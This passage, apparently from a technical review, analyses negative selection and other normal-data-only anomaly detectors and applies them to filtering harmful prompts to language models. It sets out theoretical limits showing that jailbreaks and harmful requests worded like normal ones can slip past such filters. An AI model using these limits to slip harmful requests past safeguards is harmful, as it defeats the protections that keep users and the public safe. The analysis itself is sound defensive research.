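By 2006, every known method needed exponential time or memory, and researchers began to ask whether this was unavoidable. Stibor approached the question through Boolean satisfiability, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable in a logical formula so that the whole formula is true. Satisfiability is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves it in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

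The translation treats each bit of an unknown detector as a variable, with 1 as true and 0 as false. An r-contiguous detector must differ from every self string somewhere in every window. The self string 01011, for example, has the window 010 at position 1, so the detector needs a 1 in the first place, a 0 in the second or a 1 in the third. As a logical clause, this is "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". Each window of each self string produces one such clause. In the five-bit example, the six self strings produce eighteen clauses, and the only assignments that satisfy all of them are the five r-contiguous detectors.

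This translation shows that a program for solving satisfiability problems can also find detectors. Finding detectors is therefore no harder than satisfiability, but it could be much easier, because even very easy questions, such as whether a list contains the same number twice, can be translated into satisfiability problems. To prove that finding detectors is hard, one would have to translate every satisfiability problem into a problem of finding detectors.

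There was reason to doubt that this was possible. Clauses in a general satisfiability problem can link any variables, but those for r-contiguous detectors link only neighbouring ones. A program can therefore work through the string from end to end while tracking only the last few bits, as the counting table does.

Stibor acknowledged in 2006 that the translation did not prove the problem NP-complete, but claims in later papers were less careful. Textor (2011), in *Search and Learning in the Immune System*, quotes a paper by Stibor, Timmis and two others, which concluded that generating detectors "turns out to be equivalent to an NP-complete problem". Textor also quotes another researcher's claim that negative selection could never scale to real data with many dimensions. Textor thinks such statements led people to blame the approach itself for the amount of computation its existing implementations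 needed.

The translation did let Stibor apply a theorem about satisfiability, the Lovász local lemma, to show that at least one r-contiguous detector must exist if |S| < (2ʳ/e + 1) / (2r − 1). For r = 16, this covers any self set of up to 777 strings. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, although Stibor presents it as both. Detectors can also exist for larger self sets. In the 32-bit example, 10,000 random self strings leave about 1.1 billion valid detectors on average.

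That number is also why listing every detector is infeasible in general. A program that prints a billion strings needs at least a billion steps. But a program can classify an input without printing the detectors, because it only has to determine whether at least one of them matches.

### Implicit detector sets

An implicit detector set is a data structure that gives the same answers as the full set of detectors without listing them. *Efficient Algorithms for String-Based Negative Selection* (Elberfeld and Textor, 2009) showed how to build one in polynomial time for both the r-chunk and r-contiguous rules. This disproved the claim that generating r-contiguous detectors is equivalent to an NP-complete problem, unless all NP-complete problems can be solved in polynomial time.

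As the five-bit example showed, a program that stores the windows found in the self set and flags any input containing a window it hasn't stored gives the same answers as the full set of r-chunk detectors.

The storage needed now depends on the amount of normal data, not the number of possible windows. A million prompts of 1,000 tokens contain at most 997 million windows of four tokens. At four bytes per token, these windows take up about 16 gigabytes, compared with 12.5 billion terabytes for the full table, and fit in an ordinary server's memory.

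The actual construction uses prefix trees, in which strings with the same beginning share a branch. One missing branch can represent many detectors. In the five-bit example, no self string begins with 00, so one missing branch represents both 1|000 and 1|001. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a four-token window, a branch missing at the second token leaves two tokens free, so it represents 10¹⁰ detectors.

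Elberfeld and Textor (2011), in *Negative selection algorithms on strings with efficient training and linear-time classification*, joined the trees for the different positions into an automaton, a machine that reads the input one symbol at a time and moves between a finite number of states. The automaton does not restart for each window, so it classifies a string in time proportional to l. Building it takes time proportional to |S| × l × r × |Σ|.

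For language models, the last factor multiplies the work by up to 100,000. It comes from creating an explicit branch for each missing symbol. A program that only needs to check whether a window has occurred can avoid this factor by storing the windows in a hash table, a structure for fast lookup.

The r-contiguous rule is harder because the unused windows must fit together into full-length strings. The program links each unused window to the unused windows at the next position that overlap it in r − 1 symbols. Each path from the first position to the last gives one detector, and the program removes any window that is not on such a path.

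In the five-bit example, the program removes 101 at position 3 because no r-contiguous detector can end in 101. The other nine unused windows form five paths, one for each detector.

An example this small saves no space, but larger ones do. With 10,000 random 32-bit self strings and r = 16, fewer than a million unused windows represent about 1.1 billion detectors. To classify an input, the automaton counts how many of the latest symbols match some detector and raises an alarm when the count reaches r.

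A polynomial-time algorithm can still be very slow. In Textor's comparison, the 2009 algorithm for r-contiguous detectors takes training time proportional to |S|³ × l³ × r³. For the same 10,000 strings, that is about 10²⁰ steps, far more than the counting table of D'haeseleer and colleagues would need. The 2011 version reduces this to |S| × l × r for binary strings, or about 5 million steps. These are worst-case bounds without constant factors, so they only roughly indicate actual running times. Still, the 2009 result mattered mainly as a proof, and the 2011 algorithm made the method practical.

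### Which matching rules stay hard

In 2010, Liśkiewicz and Textor worked out when this approach is possible for any kind of string detector. The full detector set flags an input exactly when some detector matches that input and nothing in the self set. A program can therefore efficiently reproduce the set's output if and only if it can efficiently decide, given the self set and an input, whether such a detector exists. This problem can be solved efficiently under the r-chunk and r-contiguous rules, but it is NP-complete under two other common rules.

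One of these uses Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two strings differ. A detector matches every string that differs from it in at most r positions. The program must then find a string that differs from the input in at most r positions and from every self string in more than r. Without the condition on the input, this is the farthest string problem, which is NP-complete, and Textor's thesis notes that adding the condition does not make it easier. The thesis also notes that several recent models of the immune system use Hamming distance, so the hard case is of practical interest to biologists.

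Under the other hard rule, a detector fixes r symbols at any positions and has wildcards elsewhere, so 1\*\*\*1 matches every five-bit string that begins and ends with 1. To flag an input, the program has to find r positions such that every self string differs from the input in at least one of them. This is the set cover problem, which requires choosing a limited number of sets that together contain every item. Here the items are the self strings, and each position's set contains the self strings that differ from the input at that position.

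NP-completeness describes how the worst-case running time grows when r can be large. If r is 3 and the strings have 50 symbols, there are only 19,600 ways to choose the positions, and a program can try them all. A wildcard rule with a small r may therefore be usable. This could be valuable because wildcard detectors, unlike r-chunk detectors, can link distant parts of an input.

If a program deliberately uses a limited number of random detectors, its chance of flagging an input depends on how many of the permitted detectors match, so simulating it exactly generally requires counting the matches. Textor's thesis gives polynomial-time methods for doing this with both r-chunk and r-contiguous detectors. The r-chunk count is easy, but Textor warns that the r-contiguous count can be too slow for large files and alphabets. Textor's software also offers a score that takes less computation, the length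 of the longest stretch in which the input agrees with any permitted r-contiguous detector.

Counting the detectors that match an input can be hard even when deciding whether any detector matches is trivial. If wildcard detectors may fix any number of symbols, every string outside the self set has a detector that fixes all its symbols and matches only that string. The full detector set therefore flags every unseen input, which is easy to compute but useless. A limited random sample of these detectors would be more useful because it would tend to miss inputs that resemble the self set. However, Liśkiewicz and Textor found that simulating such a sample can be computationally harder. In his thesis, Textor suggests that approximate counts may be good enough in practice, and he took up this idea in *Efficient Negative Selection Algorithms by Sampling and Approximate Counting* (2012).

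For the r-chunk and r-contiguous rules, the exponential computation comes from listing detectors or drawing them at random, and a program can classify inputs without doing either. Textor so rejects Stibor's conclusion that further work on negative selection is not meaningful, at least as far as it rests on the computation required. But Textor largely accepts Stibor's other criticism, that choosing a value of r is a weak way to make these detectors generalise.

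Efficient algorithms do not remove holes, because an implicit detector set gives the same answers as the full set. In the five-bit example, 01010, 10011 and 11110 still pass. With 100,000 random 32-bit self strings and r = 16, a program can easily build either automaton, but by the formula in the previous section, about 9% of all strings are holes under the r-chunk rule. Under the r-contiguous rule, at least 36% are holes, because the roughly 4,700 available detectors can cover at most 64% of the strings, even if no two match the same string.

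## Covering a space of many dimensions

A program can classify strings without listing an exponential number of detectors. However, prompt embeddings and image features are vectors of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the number of ball detectors needed to cover the space of these vectors can grow enormously with its dimensions.

### The V-detector algorithm

Gupta and Dasgupta call V-detector the most influential and popular version of negative selection for vectors. *Augmented Negative Selection Algorithm with Variable-Coverage Detectors* (Ji and Dasgupta, 2004) introduced it because balls of one fixed size are either so small that filling a large open region takes too many of them, or too large to fit into narrow gaps. V-detector makes each ball as large as possible without covering normal data.

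The program centres each ball on a random point in the unit cube [0, 1]ⁿ and gives it a radius of d − r_s, where d is the distance to the nearest normal point and r_s is the self radius. It keeps the ball only if this radius exceeds r_s.

The user also sets an expected coverage c₀. The program counts consecutive draws that land inside existing detectors, and it stops when the count reaches 1/(1 − c₀) or when it has stored a maximum number of detectors.

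Because of the minimum radius, a detector's centre must be more than 2r_s from every normal point. If r_s is 0.1, no detector can be centred on the line between two normal points less than 0.4 apart. Narrow gaps between examples therefore mostly count as normal, which is how V-detector generalises from its sample. The self radius plays much the same role as the window length r does for strings.

Ji and Dasgupta trained V-detector on 100 points from a cross-shaped region in a square, and then on 100 from a ring. In both cases, a larger self radius reduced false alarms but missed more anomalies. They attribute this trade-off to a "boundary dilemma": the self ball around a normal point at the edge of the normal region extends into the abnormal region, and the program usually cannot identify which points are at the edge.

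### What the coverage estimate measures

With c₀ at 99%, the program stops after 100 consecutive draws land inside detectors. This is weaker evidence of 99% coverage than it sounds, because detectors that cover only 97% of the cube will still catch all 100 draws about 5% of the time. The program also starts a new count after every miss, which gives it many chances to stop too early.

The problem is worse when c₀ is lower. At 80%, the test requires only five draws, and detectors that cover only half the cube have a 1 in 32 chance of passing. Stibor ran V-detector twice at this setting on the same nine normal points and got 26 detectors the first time and 11 the second.

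The rule can also keep the program running too long, because a draw that lands in a self ball resets the counter. If self balls fill 10% of the cube, the chance of 100 consecutive hits is at most 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000, even when the detectors cover everything else. The published algorithm includes another stopping condition for cases where self balls fill nearly the whole cube, but Stibor points out that it can never take effect because the program keeps resetting the count it depends on.

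A more reliable method is to draw a fixed number of random points and count how many the detectors match. Stibor, Timmis and Eckert, in *On the Use of Hyperspheres in Artificial Immune Systems*, give a worst-case formula for the number of draws:

N = 1 / (4δε²)

Estimating coverage to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes at most 50,000 random draws, regardless of the number of dimensions. *Estimating the detector coverage in a negative selection algorithm* (Ji and Dasgupta, 2005) proposed an estimate with a stated level of confidence, which can control when the program stops. Their later version, in *V-detector* (2009), aims for "probably adequate" coverage.

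All these estimates depend on where the test points come from. V-detector draws them uniformly from the cube, so 99% coverage means the detectors would catch about 99% of anomalies if anomalies were spread evenly through it. Real anomalies are spread unevenly, and a jailbreak in ordinary English, for example, is probably much closer to normal prompts than a random vector is. In many dimensions, a high coverage figure can therefore be almost meaningless.

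### How the volume of a ball changes

The volume of an n-dimensional ball of radius r is:

V(n, r) = πⁿᐟ² rⁿ / Γ(n/2 + 1)

When n is even, Γ(n/2 + 1) is the factorial of n/2, which eventually grows much faster than the numerator. The unit cube has a volume of 1, so covering it takes at least 1/V balls, even if none of them overlap or extend beyond the cube. The table shows this minimum for balls of radius 0.5, the largest that fit inside the cube.

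| Dimensions | Volume of one ball | Minimum number of balls |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.785 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.0025 | about 400 |
| 20 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | about 40 million |
| 41 | 6.4 × 10⁻²² | 1.6 × 10²¹ |
| 1,024 | about 10⁻¹²²⁰ | more than 10¹²⁰⁰ |

Stibor examined how a ball's volume changes with dimension when its radius stays fixed. A ball of radius 1 has its largest volume, about 5.3, in five dimensions. Its volume falls to 0.026 in 20 dimensions and continues towards zero as the dimension increases. Larger balls reach their maximum volume in higher dimensions, but their volume also eventually approaches zero.

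Most of the remaining volume is near the surface. For a detector of radius r in n dimensions, the share within a distance ε of the surface is 1 − (1 − ε/r)ⁿ, so in 50 dimensions the outer tenth of the radius contains 99.5% of the volume. V-detector is therefore very sensitive to the self radius. Increasing the self radius by 0.05 shrinks a detector of radius 0.5 to 0.45, which removes 99.5% of its volume.

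Other detector shapes can help to some extent. *Detector Design Considerations in High-Dimensional Artificial Immune Systems* (Bindewald, 2012) compared balls, cubes and a compromise between them called a hypersteinmetz solid. On network data, the choice of shape explained none of the variation in detection rates in two dimensions, but 86% of it in eleven. The hypersteinmetz solid did better than the ball. These results come from a single data set, and memory limits restricted how small the detectors could be. Changing the shape does not stop the number of detectors needed from growing exponentially with dimension. Covering a unit cube in n dimensions with smaller cubes of side 0.5 takes 2ⁿ of them, or about 10³⁰⁸ in 1,024 dimensions.

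### Why one ball can end the search

The minimum numbers in the table assume that every ball has the same radius. V-detector can use much larger balls, and in many dimensions a single ball can cover almost the whole cube.

This happened when Stibor ran V-detector on network connections described by 41 features. With c₀ at 99%, the program stopped after about 1.4 detectors on average, which caught fewer than 3% of attacks. Stibor and colleagues explain that the normal connections were concentrated in one part of the cube, so a ball around a random centre could become enormous before it reached them. A ball of radius 3, for example, has about 51 billion times the volume of the cube. They argue that most of the cube still lies outside the detectors, in its long corners, and that an imprecise coverage estimate hid this.

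The first part of this explanation is convincing, but the second probably is not. If most of the cube lay outside the detectors, 100 uniform draws would almost never all land inside them. Two random points in a 41-dimensional cube are about 2.6 apart on average, and the distance varies little. A ball of radius 3 around a random centre therefore contains about 96% of the cube on average, and one of radius 3.3 about 99.9%. The coverage estimate was probably close to correct, but it was useless because nearly all the attacks were in the small uncovered part, near the normal connections.

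Ball-shaped detectors cannot easily cover this part, however large they are. If there is a single normal point with self radius s, any detector that avoids its self ball must lie entirely on the far side of a flat boundary that touches the self ball. Among the points at distance 2s from the normal point, the detector can therefore match only those within 60° of the direction from the normal point to the detector's centre.

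In two dimensions, this range of directions is a third of a circle, so three detectors could be enough to surround the point. In ten dimensions, it is about 6% of all directions, and at least 18 detectors are needed. In 1,024 dimensions, more than 10⁶⁵ are needed. An anomaly at twice the self radius in a random direction would almost certainly fall outside any set of balls that a computer could store.

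### Whether the whole space matters

In *Applicability issues of the real-valued negative selection algorithms*, Ji and Dasgupta (2006) answered critics by arguing that many reported problems come from improper use or from difficulties that are not specific to negative selection. They also argued that the way the data are represented plays a major role. The calculations above are probably too pessimistic for real data, for two reasons.

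The features of real data depend on each other, so the data may lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. If both normal inputs and anomalies lie near a ten-dimensional surface in a 1,024-dimensional space, detectors surrounding one normal point need to cover only the directions along the surface. The minimum number of detectors then falls from more than 10⁶⁵ to 18.

V-detector does not benefit from this automatically, because it draws centres from the whole cube and a random point is almost never near the surface. To benefit, the developer must first find the surface and describe each input by its position on it. This description omits the input's distance from the surface, so the detector would also have to measure that distance. Otherwise it could miss an adversarial example that lies off the surface in any of the other 1,014 directions.

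The other reason is that detectors do not need to cover regions where no input will fall. A random list of pixel values looks like static, and a detector that misses most such images may still work well. But the most difficult anomalies are likely to be close to the normal data, and leaving the empty regions uncovered does not make it easier to surround that data. Placing detectors only where anomalies will appear requires some knowledge of the anomalies, which normal data alone do not provide.

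Ji and Dasgupta are right that sparse data and uninformative distances affect many methods. But the number of balls is a problem only for methods that try to cover the space outside self. *A Review on Immune-Inspired Node Fault Detection in Wireless Sensor Networks* notes that whether it is better to describe self or non-self depends on their relative sizes, which favours describing self when there are many dimensions.

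### Storing the normal points instead

A nearest-neighbour detector with threshold r_s gives the same answers as a complete set of balls. If an input's distance d from its nearest normal point is greater than r_s, a ball centred on the input with radius d − r_s overlaps no self ball, so it is a permitted detector and matches the input. No permitted detector can match an input inside a self ball. The nearest-neighbour rule is therefore an implicit detector set, like the stored windows for strings.

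V-detector differs slightly from the nearest-neighbour rule because its minimum radius rules out balls of radius r_s or less. Some inputs in narrow gaps between normal points therefore match no permitted detector. The nearest-neighbour rule flags these inputs, which are called holes.

The program must store all the normal points and search them for each new input. A million embeddings of 1,024 numbers take about 4 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Comparing a new input with all of them takes about a billion multiplications, which is practical on modern hardware but can be a heavy load for a busy service. Stibor considered exhaustive search infeasible for very large data sets and used only 1% of the network data, which left 9,727 normal connections to store.

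Approximate search methods are faster because they examine only some of the stored points, but they sometimes miss the nearest one and overestimate the distance. For this detector, such an error can cause a false alarm but cannot hide an anomaly.

Even in few dimensions, balls do not always take less memory to store than the normal data. Ji and Dasgupta tested V-detector on Iris, a data set with four measurements for each of 150 flowers. When they used all 50 flowers of the species *virginica* as the normal data, it generated 218 balls on average. For *setosa*, which is easier to separate from the other species, it needed only 20.

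The nearest-neighbour rule also needs enough examples for a new normal input to lie close to one of them. If normal inputs fill a d-dimensional surface, halving the typical distance to the nearest example takes about 2ᵈ times as many examples, or 1,024 times as many when d is 10. The rule therefore replaces exponential growth in the number of detectors with exponential growth in the number of examples. With too few examples, the developer must either accept many false alarms or choose a self radius so large that nearby anomalies also pass.

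### Why distances become less informative

Even with plenty of memory, a nearest-neighbour detector works only if anomalies are noticeably farther from the normal points than new normal inputs are. This becomes less likely as the number of independent features grows.

The squared distance between two random points in the n-dimensional unit cube is a sum of n independent terms, each averaging 1/6, so the typical distance is about √(n/6). This distance grows with n, but its standard deviation stays close to 0.24. The standard deviation is nearly half the average distance in two dimensions, but less than 2% of it in 1,024 dimensions, where the average distance is about 13.1.

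Suppose a program stores 1,000 random points and receives another random point as its input. In two dimensions, the nearest stored point is typically about 0.016 away, and the farthest is many times more distant. In 1,024 dimensions, the nearest is about 12.3 away and the farthest about 13.8, so being the nearest neighbour is weak evidence of similarity.

Irrelevant features cause the same problem. If an attack changes five features by a large amount, small random differences in a thousand others can add up to a larger distance. *An Ensemble Outlier Detection Method Based on Information Entropy-Weighted Subspaces* states that data become sparse when a detector uses all the dimensions at once, and that many conventional anomaly detectors then stop working.

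Real embeddings have correlated features, unlike random points in a cube, and similar inputs can form tight clusters, so distances between them may remain informative. The number of independent directions in which the data vary matters more than the length of the vector. A nearest-neighbour detector can therefore be useful on a good embedding with 1,024 dimensions and fail on a poor one with 50.

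Stibor and colleagues mention a suggestion to replace Euclidean distance with a higher-order norm, which gives more weight to the largest differences between individual features. This may help if anomalies change only a few features by a lot, but it does not remove the general problem, because in 1,024 dimensions the largest difference between two random points in any one feature is also almost always close to 1.

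### Recent designs that divide or compress the space

Gupta and Dasgupta list 25 notable designs from 2012 to 2020. Many are meant to place detectors more efficiently, for example by clustering the normal data, dividing the space into a grid or using an evolutionary search. More recent designs have the same purpose, and most work in far fewer dimensions than a modern embedding has.

*HD-NSA* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) divides the feature space hierarchically so that it doesn't generate redundant random candidates or compare each candidate with the whole self set. This can make the search faster, but the number of cells still grows quickly with the number of dimensions. Halving every axis once creates 1,024 cells in ten dimensions and about 10³⁰⁸ in 1,024 dimensions. A program can store only the cells that contain normal points, but this is again a description of the normal data.

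*LP-CRI* (Huang and Yang, 2025) switches to positive selection to save time. It groups similar examples into clusters and spreads a few known labels to the unlabelled examples in each cluster. It was tested on small data sets such as Iris, which has four features, and Wine, which has 13. The method reduces the need for labelled examples, but these tests provide little evidence of how it would perform in spaces with hundreds of dimensions.

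Gamberi and Bianchini (2026), in *Quantum Genetic Optimization for Negative Selection Algorithms in Anomaly Detection*, use a simulated quantum computer to search for a good detector in a space of 12 features. Each feature takes 16 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, so the circuit needs 192. The program needs labelled anomalies because it scores each candidate detector by how many known anomalies it matches. The paper therefore does not show that quantum search can find good detectors from normal data alone.

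Barontini, Masciotta and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Influence of Normalisation Procedures on a Negative Selection Algorithm*, avoid high dimensions by using several two-dimensional spaces in parallel. They simulated a bridge and monitored its temperature and four of its natural frequencies, which fall when the structure weakens. For each pair of features, their program places detectors on a regular grid, removes those too close to normal readings and shifts the ones at the boundary outwards. The finest grid they tried has 200 points along each axis, which gives 40,000 points in two dimensions and would give 320 billion in five.

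The choice of pairs strongly affected which damage the program could detect. Damage spread across the whole bridge lowered all the frequencies by similar proportions, so in a space of two frequencies, readings from the damaged bridge moved along the same line as normal ones and largely overlapped with them. Pairing a frequency with temperature worked better because damage made the frequency too low for the temperature.

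A detector that examines only pairs of features cannot catch every anomaly. Suppose three features can each be 0 or 1, and the normal inputs are 000, 011, 101 and 110. The input 111 is abnormal, but each pair of features also takes the values 1 and 1 in some normal input, so the detector must let it through. For the same reason, a detector with short windows must miss a string that recombines pieces of normal ones.

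## What training on normal data alone cannot guarantee

Better matching rules and more computing power can shrink the gaps described so far. Other limits apply to every detector trained only on normal data, and some apply even to detectors trained on known attacks.

### How far any detector can separate two kinds of input

Let P be the distribution of normal inputs and Q the distribution of harmful ones. With its threshold fixed, a detector flags some set A of inputs. Its false-alarm rate is P(A), the chance that a normal input falls in A, and its catch rate is Q(A). The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest gap between these two numbers that any set can produce:

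TV(P, Q) = max |Q(A) − P(A)| over all sets A = ½ Σ |q(x) − p(x)|

The detector's own set is one of the sets in this maximum, so:

catch rate − false-alarm rate ≤ TV(P, Q)

The proof does not depend on how the detector works or what data its developers used. The set that reaches the limit contains every input that is more likely under Q than under P.

In the following invented example, a chatbot receives four kinds of message. Within each kind, the harmful messages are worded like the normal ones.

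| Kind of message | Share of normal messages | Share of harmful messages |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday question | 70% | 10% |
| Technical question in ordinary wording | 25% | 60% |
| Elaborate role-play | 4% | 20% |
| String of symbols | 1% | 10% |

The total variation distance is 0.35 + 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.60. To reach this limit, a detector has to flag the last three kinds, which catches 90% of harmful messages but also flags 30% of normal ones. Flagging only the last two lowers false alarms to 5% but catches only 30% of harmful messages. Ranking the four kinds by rarity gives an AUROC of 0.82, which looks fairly good.

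Most of the missed messages are technical questions. Someone who asks which household chemicals produce a poisonous gas may want to prevent an accident or cause one. Requests with the same wording get the same score, so any threshold either flags both or passes both.

Several papers apply this bound to detectors of AI-written text, with human text as the normal inputs. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) shows that if human and AI text are equally common, even a detector that knows both distributions perfectly has an average error of at least ½(1 − TV), or 20% in the example above. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) considers a student whose writing has a total variation distance of only 0.05 from AI output. If the false-alarm rate for this student must stay below 1%, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI-written essays.

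The bound also applies separately to each group of normal users. In another of Garland's examples, 10% of students write within 0.05 of AI output. A detector that catches 80% of AI-written essays must then flag at least 75% of these students' honest work, or about 750 essays if 10,000 students each submit one. Garland chose these numbers for illustration. A prompt filter could similarly flag security researchers' ordinary questions, because they resemble those of attackers.

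A detector can do better with more evidence. According to *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), the total variation (TV) distance between two sources approaches 1 exponentially as the number of independent samples from the same source grows. Garland estimates that reliable detection needs roughly 1/TV² samples, or about 400 when the distance for one sample is 0.05. This may help a service that monitors whole accounts, but not if an attacker sends a single harmful request among hundreds of ordinary ones.

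### What a normal-only detector does not know

The bound holds even for a detector built with full knowledge of both distributions. A normal-only detector has no information about Q, but it can sometimes do just as well. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) constructs a case in which a score based only on the density of human text achieves the highest AUROC possible at a given total variation distance. This works because all the AI text in that case lies where human text is rare or absent.

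Ganguly and colleagues similarly assume that adversarial prompts must deviate from typical language. Their theorems give the expected values of certain measures when two whole distributions differ, so they do not guarantee that any particular harmful prompt looks unusual.

Almost no single anomaly score can guarantee detection when harmful inputs can follow any distribution. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) extends an earlier proof that, for almost any anomaly score, some other distribution of inputs produces the same distribution of scores as normal data. The only condition is that different inputs sometimes share a score. Suppose a common request and a harmful one both score 0.3. Replacing every copy of the first with the second changes the inputs but not the distribution of scores. A second score may reveal this substitution, but the same argument applies to inputs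 that share both scores.

### Why "rare" depends on the representation

Many detectors trained only on normal data flag inputs in regions where normal data has low density. Density is probability per unit of volume, so it changes when a different representation stretches or compresses the space.

Suppose each input is a number between 0 and 1, with 99% of normal inputs spread evenly over the lower half of the interval and 1% spread evenly over the upper half. The densities are 1.98 and 0.02, so a density detector flags the upper half. If we stretch the lower half to cover 0 to 0.995 and squeeze the upper half into the remaining 0.005, no information is lost, and the squeezed part still contains 1% of normal inputs. But its density is now 0.01/0.005 = 2, while the density of the stretched part is about 0.995, so the detector scores the rare inputs as the most normal.

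For an invertible change of coordinates f, the general rule is:

new density at f(x) = old density at x / |det J(x)|

Here |det J(x)| is the factor by which f expands volume near x. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, use this rule to prove three results, all of which assume that the detector knows the true density exactly:

- Under weak conditions, some change of coordinates makes the density the same everywhere, so that it no longer distinguishes any input from another.
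- Another change can give the inputs almost any chosen ranking by density, and it only has to alter one coordinate.
- In two or more dimensions, one can exchange the densities of a normal input and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

Le Lan and Dinh also give an example with ordinary pixel values. In a mostly black image, white pixels are about a thousand times rarer than black ones, but their colours also fill a thousandth of the volume that black colours fill, so both have the same density. A perfect density model flags a particular shade of dark grey instead of the white pixels that a person would notice.

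These results show that a good density estimate is not enough to detect harmful inputs. The representation must also place those inputs in sparse regions, and normal data alone cannot show whether it does. The results do not show that density-based detection fails on any particular embedding, since developers rarely choose coordinates to defeat their own detector. *Position* makes a related criticism of detectors that use features from a trained classifier. A network trained only to tell cats from dogs may confidently classify an aeroplane as one of them, because it never had to learn what distinguishes either animal from other things.

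One remedy is to divide the density of normal data by a background density that represents anomalies. Changing coordinates scales both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. However, this requires guessing how anomalies are distributed. Using a plain density detector also involves such a guess, since it is equivalent to using a uniform background. V-detector also depends on the choice of coordinates, because it draws candidate centres uniformly from the unit cube.

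Probabilities of discrete inputs depend on which inputs count as the same, though not on coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh mention the choice of tokens as an example. One tokeniser may give two spellings of a word the same token while another separates them, which changes how rare each spelling appears.

### When out-of-distribution detection is learnable

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) used learning theory to study whether a detector's error approaches the lowest achievable level as the number of normal examples grows. Their paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extends their 2022 conference paper and covers many possible pairs of normal and anomalous distributions. The detector is trained only on normal examples, but its errors on both normal and anomalous inputs count.

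If every pair of normal and anomalous distributions is possible, no algorithm can succeed for all of them. A detector can avoid all errors on normal inputs by accepting everything, or all errors on anomalies by rejecting everything, but it cannot avoid both kinds of error where the two distributions overlap. The best compromise depends on how common anomalies are, and collecting more normal examples does not reveal this.

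Learning to detect anomalies from normal data alone can remain impossible even if normal and anomalous inputs never overlap. Fang and colleagues proved this for broad families of classifiers with finite VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points that a family's classifiers can label in every possible way. A finite VC dimension is enough for learning when examples of both classes are available. For the standard neural networks they studied, learning from normal data without overlap is possible if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

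Prompts of limited length meet this condition, but that is of little practical use because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. Unless something is known about how prompts relate to each other, any unseen prompt could be normal or harmful, so the only safe strategy is to accept only exact copies of the examples.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever a family of finite VC dimension contains a perfect detector. In their counterexample, each detector accepts every point from 0 to 1 except one. If all the anomalies fall on a single point, a learner cannot tell from normal examples which point it is.

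They also proved that if all we know is that normal and anomalous inputs never coincide, no method can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α), where α is the share of anomalies. If 1% of inputs are anomalous, this bound is 0.99%, so in the worst case a detector barely improves on the 1% error from accepting every input.

Stronger assumptions make learning possible. Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish cases where learning eventually succeeds with enough data from cases where a sample size fixed in advance is enough for every distribution that meets the assumptions.

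| Assumption about normal and anomalous inputs | Learnable with enough data? | Is a fixed sample size enough? |
|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | No | No |
| They are more than a known distance τ apart | Yes | Yes, if the normal region has a known maximum width |
| They never coincide, and the density of one kind changes smoothly within known limits | Yes | Yes, if the normal region has a known maximum width |
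| They never coincide, and the normal region is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
| As above, and normal inputs have a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Assuming that the normal region is convex does not help if nearly all normal inputs lie on a circle. For any finite sample, the polygon with the sampled points as its corners touches the circle only at those points, so almost every new normal input falls outside it.

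When normal and anomalous inputs are more than τ apart, the successful method accepts every input within τ of a normal example. This is the nearest-neighbour rule from the previous section, with τ as the self radius. The guarantee requires knowing τ in advance, and τ cannot be determined from normal examples. Even when τ is known, the number of normal examples needed can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

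These results help explain why far out-of-distribution inputs are easier to detect than near ones. Fang and colleagues describe whether near detection is feasible as an open question. Garov and Chaudhuri partly answer it using smoothness assumptions, but nobody can check from normal data alone whether attacks satisfy them.

### A case where negative selection does have a guarantee

A related theory assumes that the true normal region belongs to a known family of regions. The standard method accepts an input only if it lies in every region of the family that contains all the examples. Theorists call the set of accepted inputs the closure of the sample. The true region itself contains all the examples, so the closure lies within it and the method never accepts an anomaly.

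The closure may also exclude most normal inputs. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) reviews a theorem on when the closure becomes accurate enough: the family of all finite intersections of the regions must have a finite VC dimension. Half-planes, the regions on one side of a straight line, fail this test because their intersections include polygons with any number of sides. A learner can easily find the line from examples on both sides, but examples from one side are not enough in general.

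Ben-David and colleagues then settled the case in which the learner must choose a region from the original family instead of an intersection. The family must have a finite VC dimension. Any sample must also have a limited list of regions that contain it, with each point outside the sample's closure lying in only a small share of those regions. For some families that meet both requirements, only a learner that makes random choices can succeed.

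A complete set of r-chunk detectors is guaranteed to catch every anomaly if the true normal set can be defined by listing the windows allowed at each position. The detectors accept exactly the crossover closure of the self set, which is the smallest set definable in this way that contains the self set. When the condition holds, every hole is therefore a normal input that the sample missed.

The expected false-alarm rate is at most K/(n + 1), where K is the number of allowed windows across all positions and n is the number of independent normal examples. This is because a new normal input causes a false alarm only if it contains a window that none of the examples contain, and among n + 1 inputs, each window can be unique to at most one. For 32-bit strings with r = 16, K is at most about 1.1 million, so about 111 million examples are always enough to bring the expected rate below 1%. Real data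 may need far fewer examples because the same windows recur.

The assumption about windows is essential. When windows cover two words, it fails for the question about killing a neighbour, because every word pair in that question also appears in harmless questions. In that case, more normal examples can only add holes.

### Average coverage and a determined attacker

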